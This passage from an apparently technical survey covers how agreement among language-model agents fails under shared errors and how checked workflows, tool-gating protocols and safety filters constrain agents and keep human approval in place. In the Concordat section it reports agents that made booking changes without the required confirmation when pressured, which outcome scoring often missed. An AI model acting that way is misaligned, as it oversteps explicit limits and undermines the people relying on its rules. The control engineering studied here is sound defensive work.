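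Ruan and colleagues therefore accept an answer only if at least α agents support it for β rounds in a row. With α = 2 and β = 2, the switch from 17 to 13 restarts the count, and the system reports 13 after the third round. One agent acts as leader, collects answers from a majority in each round and sends them to all the agents for revision. Because the leader doesn't wait for the slowest agents, the system finished 1.2 to 20 times faster than the methods it was compared with, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 per cent of theirs.

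The paper also proves that an answer eventually arrives and that later answers are never worse than earlier ones. The first guarantee requires a majority of the agents to keep running and messages to arrive within a bounded time from some point on. The proof allows agents to crash but not to mislead. The second guarantee depends on a bolder assumption, that an agent which reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them.

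Ruan and colleagues tested this assumption by letting a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, read each other's answers. On competition problems, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 3 to 54 per cent, and the stronger one's from 70 to 72 per cent. But the assumption requires that no individual answer get worse, and some can even when the average rises. The assumption also fits poorly with the premature agreement that Pitre and colleagues found in most failed debates. The stability rule is still a sensible way to decide when to stop, but two agents that share a mistake can easily repeat it for two rounds.

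### Agreement on the wrong figure

The trimming filter can discard the correct value. Suppose seven agents estimate the valve's closing time. Five use the manufacturer's data sheet, which is outdated, and report one second. The other two use the maintenance log and correctly report two seconds. A filter set for two faults discards the two highest and two lowest figures, so the group settles on one second. The result still meets the theorem's guarantee, since all five agents in the majority are honest.

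Discussion can also move a group towards a false belief. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's view. The models sometimes moved beyond the other agent's view or away from it, which an agent averaging the two views would not do. Some drifted towards believing the claim whether or not it was true. Even a drift of two percentage points per round would take a group from 30 per cent confidence to certainty in 35 rounds.

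Dhayalkar fed the measured behaviour into simulations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups became confident in false claims, and how the agents were connected made almost no difference. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

### What a majority vote adds

Many designs take a vote instead of waiting for everyone to agree. If each of three agents has a probability *p* of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

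3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.1 this is 0.028, so voting removes almost three quarters of the errors. More agents help further.

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases something such as an outdated data sheet misleads all the agents at once. In the other cases they err independently, often enough that each agent is still wrong in 10 per cent of all cases.

| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of each agent's errors shared |
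|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Adding voters cannot bring the majority's error rate below the shared 5 per cent. With nine agents, the common-cause error makes the majority wrong more than fifty times as often as it would be if the agents erred independently, even though no agent's own error rate is higher.

The same problem arises when one agent checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim. If the checkers have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability is

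*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims, another accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the weaker checker shares all of the better checker's errors, and the rate is 5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written verdicts, the rate is 2.1 per cent. The weaker checker then catches 57 per cent of the better checker's errors, rather than the 90 per cent it would catch if their errors were independent.

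### Programs by separate authors

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a vote between the versions is supposed to mask each team's mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether the versions fail independently.

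Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

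About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programmers could easily make each of these mistakes independently, and attending different universities did not prevent them from doing so.

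Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts. They did not claim that it never works. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The dispute is hard to settle by testing at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

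*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in three programming languages, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same circle.

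Voting cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures, a reduction of more than 99.9 per cent. Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, and that seems right for a program that costs little to generate three times. But it would be wrong to multiply the three failure rates together and put the result in a safety case.

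Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

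### Shared errors between language models

Judgements in ordinary language show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation φ between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts *k* correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

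*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and a predicted 94 per cent for independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of interpretation, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such sentences.

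*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a vote among 15 models on legal questions with fixed answers. The vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent, but the vote often missed the correct answer because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

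Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were accurate or if both came from the same developer.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, by vote or otherwise, can therefore be right on at most 94.8 per cent of these problems. Because the estimate rests on only 17 cases, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere between 3 and 8 per cent. Discussion might exceed the 94.8 per cent limit, because agents can arrive at an answer that none of them gave at first.

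Chen also shows that the average correlation between pairs of models is not enough to calculate the floor. Two groups can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every member fails at once. To find the floor, a designer has to count these joint failures on questions with known answers.

### Getting more from agreement

Using models from different developers helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that rate rose slightly.

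Using different evidence is likely to help more. One agent could work from the data sheet and another from the maintenance log, and a technician could time the valve. An outdated data sheet would mislead only one of the three, even if both agents ran on the same model. If all three sources gave a figure of one second, the engineer would have much better grounds for accepting it than if seven agents had read the same page.

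Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, and some older safety systems act on it. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately developed programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs' results differed. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and a difference above a set threshold disconnected the system, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without it. Neither design has to work out which program is right. The pressure-vessel workflow could do the same by leaving the setting at 11.0 bar whenever two estimates of the closing time differ. One faulty agent could then block every change, but this would delay the work without making it less safe.

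Even when agents agree, a test for contradictions can expose some of their errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this is clear even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. The hazards and tests agents could each judge "the valve closes within 1.5 seconds" and, in a fresh session, "the valve takes longer than 1.5 seconds". But an agent that trusts the outdated data sheet will pass this test, because it will accept the first claim and reject the second. To find that error, somebody has to check the maintenance log or time the valve.

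## Checked message structures around language-model agents

Designers can prove that a language model's report goes to the right agents in the right order, though nobody can prove that its content, such as a closing time, is correct. They fix the flow of messages before the agents run and assume nothing about each model call except the type of its output, such as a number of seconds or a yes or no. This gives a structural guarantee, a proved property of the message flow that holds whatever the messages contain.

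The idea comes from session types, which computer scientists have studied since the 1990s. Just as an ordinary type describes a piece of data, a session type describes a conversation, for example "send a number, receive a yes or no, stop". A compiler can check that a program follows that pattern. Multiparty session types start from one global protocol for a whole group and derive each member's part from it, which is called projection. If the protocol satisfies certain conditions and every member follows its part, the group cannot deadlock and no member receives a message of the wrong type. No compiler can check a language model in this way, so ordinary code around the model has to send the messages or restrict what the model can do.

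### A language for workflows

In the approach of Bollig and colleagues, ordinary code sends all the messages. They designed a small language for describing how a group of agents works together, and released a Python version called ZipperGen. Apart from the empty workflow, the language has five constructs:

- `msg A(x) -> B(y)`: agent A sends the value x, and agent B stores it as y.
- `act A: y = f(x)`: agent A runs f on x and stores the result as y. Here f can be a model call, a tool, an ordinary function or a person's decision.
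- `P1; P2`: the agents carry out P1 and then P2.
- `if c@B then P1 else P2`: agent B alone decides which branch the group takes.
- `while c@B do P1 exit P2`: agent B alone decides whether to repeat P1 or go on to P2.

One agent therefore makes each decision, and the other agents have to learn the outcome. The paper's main example shows why this is difficult. A planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, the planner sends the plan to a human reviewer, whose critique goes to an orchestrator. Either way, the planner then sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the same orchestrator.

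Suppose the orchestrator receives the executor's result first. If there is a review, the orchestrator should wait for the critique, but if there isn't, waiting would block it forever. It cannot tell the two cases apart, because a fast executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. The planner therefore has to send the orchestrator a control message specifying whether there is a review.

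Ordinary messages cannot always replace control messages. In a second example, one agent tosses a coin until it gets tails, and another must perform one step per toss. Only the first agent sees the coin, so the second needs a signal in every round to know how many steps to take.

Projection adds these control messages, so the designer doesn't have to write them. For each agent, the software keeps the agent's own actions from the workflow, turns each message it is involved in into a send or a receive, and drops everything else. At a decision, the owner's program gets the condition, followed by a control message to every other agent that has a role in either branch. Those agents' programs wait for that message and branch accordingly. For *n* agents and a workflow with *s* elements, the local programs together have at most *ns* + 2(*n* − 1)*s* elements, so they stay manageable.

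Standard multiparty session types reject some protocols during projection, because an agent that nobody informs about a decision must behave consistently in both branches. Explicit control messages make projection work for every workflow in the language.

### The deadlock-freedom result

Bollig and colleagues prove that for every well-typed workflow, the local programs produced by projection are deadlock-free. "Well-typed" means that every message carries the number and types of values its receiver expects, and that actions and conditions use their agent's variables correctly. "Deadlock-free" means that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. If D stands for the local programs, the definition is:

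for every M in ⟦D⟧ₚᵣₑ there is an M′ in ⟦D⟧ such that M ⪯ M′

Here ⟦D⟧ₚᵣₑ is the set of partial runs and ⟦D⟧ is the set of complete runs, in which every agent has finished and has received every message sent to it. M ⪯ M′ means M′ continues M. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result.

An informal argument shows why some agent can always take a step until the workflow is complete. Before then, there is an earliest step that some agent has not completed, and every agent has finished everything before it. If that step is an action, its agent can carry it out. If it is an unsent message, the sender can send it because the channels have no size limit. If the message is already waiting, the receiver has read all earlier messages on that channel, so it can read this one next. A decision consists of a choice by its owner followed by control messages, so the same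 reasoning applies. The full proof is difficult mostly because, in some runs, some agents start the next part of the workflow while others are still working on the previous one.

A companion theorem shows that, apart from the control messages, every complete run of the local programs is a run of the global workflow, and the local programs can produce every run of the workflow. Reviewers can therefore read the workflow instead of a separate program for each agent.

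The result concerns what *can* happen next, and doesn't guarantee that the computer will give every agent its turn or that a run will finish by a particular time.

### The pressure-vessel change as a workflow

The request to raise the shut-off setting could look like this, with the ordinary program that loads new software into the controller as a sixth participant, the installer:

```
 1  act Requirements: spec = revise(request)
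 2  msg Requirements(spec) -> Hazards(spec)
 3  act Hazards: (analysis, closing) = analyse(spec)
 4  msg Hazards(spec, analysis) -> Code(spec, analysis)
 5  act Code: program = change(spec, analysis)
 6  msg Code(program) -> Tests(program)
 7  act Tests: (report, closing) = simulate(program)
 8  msg Hazards(analysis, closing) -> Engineer(analysis, closing_h)
 9  msg Tests(program, report, closing)
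        -> Engineer(program, report, closing_t)
10  act Engineer: approved = review(analysis, program, report)
11  if (approved and closing_h = closing_t)@Engineer then
12      msg Engineer(program) -> Installer(program)
13      act Installer: status = install(program)
    else
14      act Installer: status = keep_current_setting()
```

Language models carry out lines 1, 3, 5 and 7, a person carries out line 10, and ordinary code does the rest. If the hazards agent enters a closing time of one second and the tests agent enters two, the condition in line 11 is false and the setting stays at 11.0 bar, even if the engineer has clicked "approve" by mistake. The installer gets the program from the engineer, not the code agent, so it cannot install a later version that she has never seen. The tests agent receives only the program, so it cannot copy the hazards agent's closing time unless the code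 agent has put the figure in a comment.

Actions by different agents happen in a fixed order only if a chain of messages connects them, so the order of the lines does not fully determine the order of events. For instance, the hazards agent may send line 8 before or after the code agent starts line 5, and nothing depends on which happens first. But the installation in line 13 has to come after the approval, because the installer cannot act until the engineer's control message arrives.

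Suppose a designer lets the code agent send the program straight to the installer, which installs it while the engineer is still reading. This workflow is also well-typed and deadlock-free. It has the same structure as the planner example, where the executor carries out the plan while the reviewer is still examining it. Bollig and colleagues note that this review influences the final answer but does not delay execution. That may be fine for a draft report, but on the pressure vessel it would put an unapproved setting into operation. Someone still has to check that the workflow requires approval before installation. If it does, projection preserves that order.

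ZipperGen handles the engineer's review like any other action, as a task that can stay open for days. It saves messages, decisions and results in a database, so after a restart it continues from the last saved point without asking her again. ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents* describes a viewer that shows the run as a chart of messages, where clicking on a human action opens its context for review.

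### Workflows written at run time

Like a fixed sequence of forms, this workflow has no place for the manufacturer's letter about slow valves. ZipperGen can handle such surprises by letting a language model write a new workflow during the run. This planning model receives a description of the task, the current input values, and lists of the available agents and the actions they may perform. It returns a workflow in the same language as the original, which the software then checks, projects and runs.

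The deadlock-freedom result holds for every well-typed workflow, whoever wrote it. The model only has to write a global text that passes the checks. If it wrote a separate program for each agent instead, it would have to match every send with a receive in every branch and for every possible timing.

The planner could have one agent extract the closing times mentioned in the letter while another searches the maintenance log, and then return both figures. The new workflow runs in isolation, with agents created for it. It cannot use the main workflow's agents or variables and affects that workflow only through the value it returns, so it cannot move or remove the engineer's approval in line 10. Its actions can still have effects outside the software, so the designer has to leave "install" off the planner's list of actions. The planner may write only straight sequences of listed actions unless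 the designer explicitly allows branches and loops.

Bollig and colleagues tested this on a small calculation, (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − *x*), which the planner had to divide among three calculator agents. When *x* = 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions set the result of the whole calculation to 0. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run. Two small Qwen models and GPT-4o mini never produced an acceptable workflow. GPT-4.1 produced one at the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of these workflows gave the right answer. The other four passed every check and ran without deadlock, but returned −10 because they replaced only the division with 0.

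These models are well behind today's, which should write valid workflows more reliably. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiparty session types to constrain a model while it writes, so that it can only produce more detailed versions of a protocol that remain free of deadlock. Frontier models could also write valid versions without these constraints, but they covered a limited range of the protocols.

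### Agents that choose their own actions

A model inside a ZipperGen workflow fills in values and never decides whom to contact. Many developers want agents with more freedom. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a checked protocol helps when agents choose their own messages and tools.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for 48 tasks, and a model checker searched each protocol for deadlocks and similar faults. When the checker found a run that failed, Claude used that run to repair the protocol. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs. Xia and colleagues describe a typical fault in which a reviewer stopped after three approvals, even though a developer whose build failed might need another review. The repaired reviewer stops only when every developer has reported being done. Protocols that used only locks all passed the first check,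 so the difficulty came from combining messages with retries and branches.

Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks with a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, under four arrangements with 432 runs each. In two thirds of the runs they deliberately caused one or two faults.

| Arrangement | All objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator handles all messages and locks for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
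| Agents act themselves, and a monitor rejects undeclared channels, message types and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Agents have the protocol only in their prompts | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Agents share a chat room and have no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator, the strictest arrangement, deadlocked least often, but it finished fewer than half of the tasks because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. The monitor allowed agents to recover and still blocked 1,354 invalid operations. It did not check the order of steps, and Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that departed from that order. Which arrangement is better depends on the consequences of an unfinished task. For the pressure vessel, the setting would stay at 11.0 bar for another day, so I would accept the mediator's lower completion rate. A plant that needs an answer within minutes may be unable to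 accept that rate.

The checking itself also helped. In a separate comparison with the same monitor, 31.1 per cent of runs deadlocked or livelocked with protocols that had failed the check, compared with 14.1 per cent with protocols that had passed. But the model checker allowed at most three waiting messages per channel by default, and it did not check for livelock. For some of the hardest tasks, the repairs simplified the protocol until the checker could finish in time, so it verified a simpler process than the task called for.

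*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library, enforces the order of steps by changing which tools a model has. An agent follows a finite-state protocol of the kind described earlier for the contract net. Each tool is legal only in certain states, and before every turn the library offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. If the model calls another tool anyway, the library rejects the call before it has any effect. The model can request a step reserved for a person, but only the person can complete it.

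Concordat also checks the protocol when a developer defines it. Every state must be reachable and have a route to an ending. Developers can extend an existing agent, but not in a way that bypasses its rules. For example, if a refund agent has to verify the customer's identity and obtain approval, the library rejects an extended version with an "instant refund" tool that skips both.

Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 always followed this rule. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to be impatient. When the agent first asked for confirmation, they replied with something like "just do it and stop asking", and said "yes" only if the agent asked again.

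| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The constrained agent could only score zero violations, because the same test for words such as "yes" and "yeah" both unlocked its tools and counted the violations. That test would also accept "yes, but not that one", and Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use. The informative result is that the standard agent broke a clearly stated rule in about a quarter of its runs once someone pushed against it.

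Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, although 128 runs are too few to rule out a loss of ten percentage points with Haiku. The standard Haiku agent completed 13 runs that the Concordat agent did not, and 11 of those ended with the Concordat agent handing an uncooperative customer to a human. Before the gpt-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi added an instruction to ask again instead.

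Scoring by outcome missed most of the violations that Sikaroudi checked it against. In the first set of Haiku runs, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks but still received full marks for eight of them, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. A test of the pressure-vessel workflow that checks only the final setting would also miss violations that end in the correct setting.

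On the vessel, the code agent would have no "install" tool until the engineer's signature moved the protocol into its approved state. Until then, the operator who is tired of false trips and wants 11.5 bar tonight could not get the agent to install that setting, however hard he pressed it.

### What XFlow and Lean4Agent verify

An agent can use only permitted tools and send messages in the correct order, yet still produce output that is unfit for others to use. XFlow and Lean4Agent address different parts of this problem.

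*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for writing a workflow as a readable document with marked sections that a compiler can process. Before the run, the compiler checks that every name refers to something, that agents read and write only what they are allowed to, and that every transition leads to an existing stage. During the run, an agent's output starts as "proposed", becomes "validated" once it has the right form, and becomes "committed" once it meets a further condition, such as a person's approval.

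Authors can also move calculations out of the prompts and into ordinary code. For the pressure vessel, they could supply the formula for the peak pressure. If somebody corrects the closing time from one second to two, XFlow marks the old peak of 11.9 bar as outdated and calculates 12.1. A rule can then send the change back to the hazards agent.

In customer-service tests, this structure mainly improved how well agents followed the rules while completing tasks. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a plain agent completed 99.1 per cent of the telecom tasks but followed all the rules in only 63.7 per cent. With XFlow, both figures were 100 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, improved only from 77.2 to 82.5 per cent on the rules, so the protocol evidently did not enforce all of them. Li and colleagues took the scoring rules from the benchmark's policy text, and some of the gain may reflect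 rules that the protocol enforced directly, as with Concordat.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, check whether a workflow makes sense before anyone runs it. The system has three layers:

1. **Structure.** Lean checks, for example, that no step reads a variable that no earlier step has written.
2. **Conditions.** Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.
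3. **Records of runs.** After a run, the system looks for the step that failed to meet its postconditions. It uses Lean or ordinary code where possible, and a language model for conditions that exist only in prose.

The second layer assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce an output that satisfies its postconditions. This assumption is called LLMExec. The proof therefore covers the plan, and the third layer checks whether the assumption held in a particular run. In one faulty workflow, a step had to confirm a software fix using evidence from an earlier step, but it ran without access to the earlier conversation. If the pressure-vessel workflow passed on "peak 11.9 bar" without the closing time, this kind of check would detect the omission, provided somebody had listed the closing time as a precondition.

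On 50 hard software problems, workflows that passed the second layer solved 58.3 per cent on average, and those that failed it solved 43.5 per cent. Each group had only three workflows, so the better ones may have differed in other ways too. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers restored the missing context in one failing workflow. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52 to 62 per cent and GLM-5's from 48 to 60.

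A language model wrote the conditions, and mistakes in them could have made the results unreliable. The researchers checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors. Correcting these did not change whether any workflow passed.

| System | What it checks before the run | What it enforces during the run |
|---|---|---|
| ZipperGen | Message types; deadlock freedom follows by proof | Order of messages and ownership of decisions |
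| TraceFix | Deadlock freedom within limits on waiting messages | Permitted channels, message types and locks |
| Concordat | Every state has a route to an ending | Which tools the model can use in each state |
| XFlow | Names, permissions and transitions | When an output becomes available to other agents |
| Lean4Agent | Earlier steps supply what later steps need | Nothing, but it can examine the record afterwards |

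### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Bollig and colleagues treat an action as an event that can always happen, but a real call to a language model may never return. Every agent that needs the result then keeps waiting. This does not contradict their theorem, because the run could continue if the call returned. They leave timeouts to future work, but a designer can already wrap each call in ordinary code that returns "no answer" after ten minutes, and add a branch for that value. The wrapped call always returns something of the right type, so the workflow keeps its guarantee and the agents can continue.

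A loop that never ends also passes the checks. If the requirements and hazards agents revise each other's work until both accept it, the theorem requires only that the loop's owner could decide to stop after any round. Bollig and colleagues avoid the problem in an example where two models compare their verdicts on a diagnosis. The loop stops when the models agree or reach a maximum number of rounds, and the answer is "unknown" if they still disagree. This limit depends on a counter in ordinary code, which somebody has to check separately.

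Type checks catch few wrong answers. A field for the closing time can reject "probably fast enough" or a negative number, but it accepts both one second and two seconds, regardless of which is correct. If the hazards and tests agents both rely on the outdated data sheet, the comparison in line 11 will show no mismatch.

The guarantees also cover only the channels the designer included in the model. If the agents' tools also lock the simulator and the specification file, the agents can still deadlock over those locks, because the workflow doesn't include them. TraceFix can detect such a deadlock because its protocols include locks, but only if the author has declared the locks involved.

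Agents that can write files or use a network may be able to reach each other, or the plant, by routes outside the workflow. For the pressure vessel, the rule that no setting goes live before the engineer approves it holds only if no program except the installer can write to the controller. The controller's own access settings have to enforce that restriction.

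## Safety filters between agents and the plant

The controller's access settings can stop everyone except the installer from changing its software, but they don't protect against an approved change that turns out to be dangerous. To guard against that, engineers place a safety filter directly in front of the machine. The filter is a program simple enough to verify, and it accepts, alters or replaces the actions that a flexible program proposes. A railway interlocking is a filter of this kind for the signaller's requests.

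### The Simplex architecture

Much of the theory comes from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which has three parts. An advanced controller does the useful work and does not need to be verified. A backup controller does little more than keep the machine safe, and engineers verify it before use. A decision module, also verified, selects at short intervals which of the two is in control. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among the applications. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined roll and pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

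The decision module has to switch to the backup before anything has gone wrong, because machines take time to respond. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore distinguishes a safe region, in which the machine is within its limits, from a smaller recoverable region, in which the backup can keep it within those limits indefinitely. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 km/h is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable region because it can't brake in time.

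### A filter for the pressure vessel

Suppose agents adjust the feed to a second, larger vessel while it runs. Its limit is again 12 bar. The pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second, the feed valve needs five seconds to close, and the pressure stops rising once it has closed. The backup controller only closes the valve. The decision module reads an accurate sensor once a second.

After the backup takes over, the pressure can still rise by 0.2 × 5 = 1 bar, so with the valve open the vessel is recoverable up to 11 bar. A filter that waited for a reading of 11 could act too late, because the pressure might pass 11 just after a reading. The designer has to allow for one more second:

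12 − 0.2 × (5 + 1) = 10.8 bar

The filter closes the valve at any reading of 10.8 bar or more, whatever the agents say.

To prove that this is enough, let *p* be the pressure and *r* the number of seconds the valve still needs to close, which is 5 when it is open and 0 when it is shut. A state is recoverable if *p* + 0.2*r* ≤ 12. If the vessel starts in such a state, there are two cases at each reading:

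- **The agents keep control.** The reading is below 10.8 bar, so one second later the pressure is below 11.0. Even with the valve fully open, *p* + 0.2*r* is then below 12.
- **The backup has control.** In each second, *p* rises by at most 0.2 while 0.2*r* falls by 0.2, so the sum cannot grow. Once the valve has shut, the pressure stops rising.

Every recoverable state therefore leads to another recoverable state, and by induction the pressure never exceeds 12 bar. The argument holds for any language model, prompt or attack, provided that the agents can affect the pressure only through this valve and cannot bypass the filter.

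It does depend on every figure about the plant. The table shows what happens if one of them is wrong and the filter still acts at 10.8 bar.

| Actual conditions | Correct threshold | Worst peak with the filter at 10.8 bar |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10.8 bar | 12.0 bar |
| Pressure rises by 0.3 bar per second | 10.2 bar | 12.6 bar |
| Valve needs seven seconds | 10.4 bar | 12.4 bar |
| Filter misses one reading | 10.6 bar | 12.2 bar |
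| Sensor reads 0.2 bar too low | 10.6 bar | 12.2 bar |

A new feed pump could cause the first of these errors even if nobody changes the software. The proof would still be correct, but only for the vessel with its old pump. Whoever replaces a pump or services the valve therefore has to know which figures the filter relies on.

As the missed reading illustrates, the backup and the decision module must run correctly in every control cycle, a requirement stated in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). If they share a computer with the agents, an operating system crash can stop all of them at once. The design in *S3A* puts the backup and the decision module on a separate chip, where the decision module also monitors the main computer for signs of intrusion.

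For the vessel, one line of arithmetic gives the recoverable region. Most machines have more variables, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies describing this region as the main constraint on a good switching rule. If the estimate is too large, the guarantee is false, and if it is too small, the backup takes over needlessly. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues avoid calculating the region in advance by checking proposed commands while the system runs, so even the backup controller can be unverified. They proved the method safe and applied it to groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft whose controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

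### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Closing the valve is a crude response. If the agents set the speed of a pump that responds almost at once, a filter can reduce the speed and leave the valve as a last resort. A common method uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

and chooses the permitted action closest to what the agents asked for. The nearer the edge, the more slowly they may approach it.

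With *h* = 10.8 − *p* and α = 0.1 per second, the pressure may rise by at most 0.1 × (10.8 − *p*) bar per second. Below 8.8 bar, this allows the full 0.2 bar per second, so the filter changes nothing. The limit falls to 0.1 at 9.8 bar and 0.02 at 10.6 bar. The pressure approaches 10.8 bar without reaching it, so the valve stays open. But going from 8.8 to 10.6 bar takes more than 20 seconds instead of 9.

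### Several agents with one limit

Actions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose two agents each control a feed that can raise the pressure by up to 0.15 bar per second on its own. A filter that considers only its own feed would act at 12 − 0.15 × 6 = 11.1 bar. With both feeds open, the pressure rises by 0.3 bar per second and can reach 11.1 + 0.3 × 6 = 12.9 bar, even though each filter's calculation is correct for its own feed.

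A single filter for both feeds solves the problem by acting at 10.2 bar. Alternatively, each agent can get a fixed share of the allowed pressure rise. If each is limited to 0.1 bar per second, the two together stay within 0.2 bar per second, and both filters can act at 10.8 bar without information about the other agent's plans. However, an agent cannot use the other's share even when the other feed is idle.

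Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, prevent collisions between robots by giving each robot a share of a joint limit. If two robots approach each other at speed Δ*v* and each can brake at rate *a*, they need a distance of Δ*v*²/4*a* to stop closing the gap. They are recoverable if the distance between them is at least this much plus the minimum separation. To keep them recoverable, a weighted sum of their accelerations must stay within a limit. Each robot keeps its own term of the sum within half of that limit, so the pair stays within the full limit without negotiating. This rules out some safe combinations, such as one robot braking hard while the other carries on.

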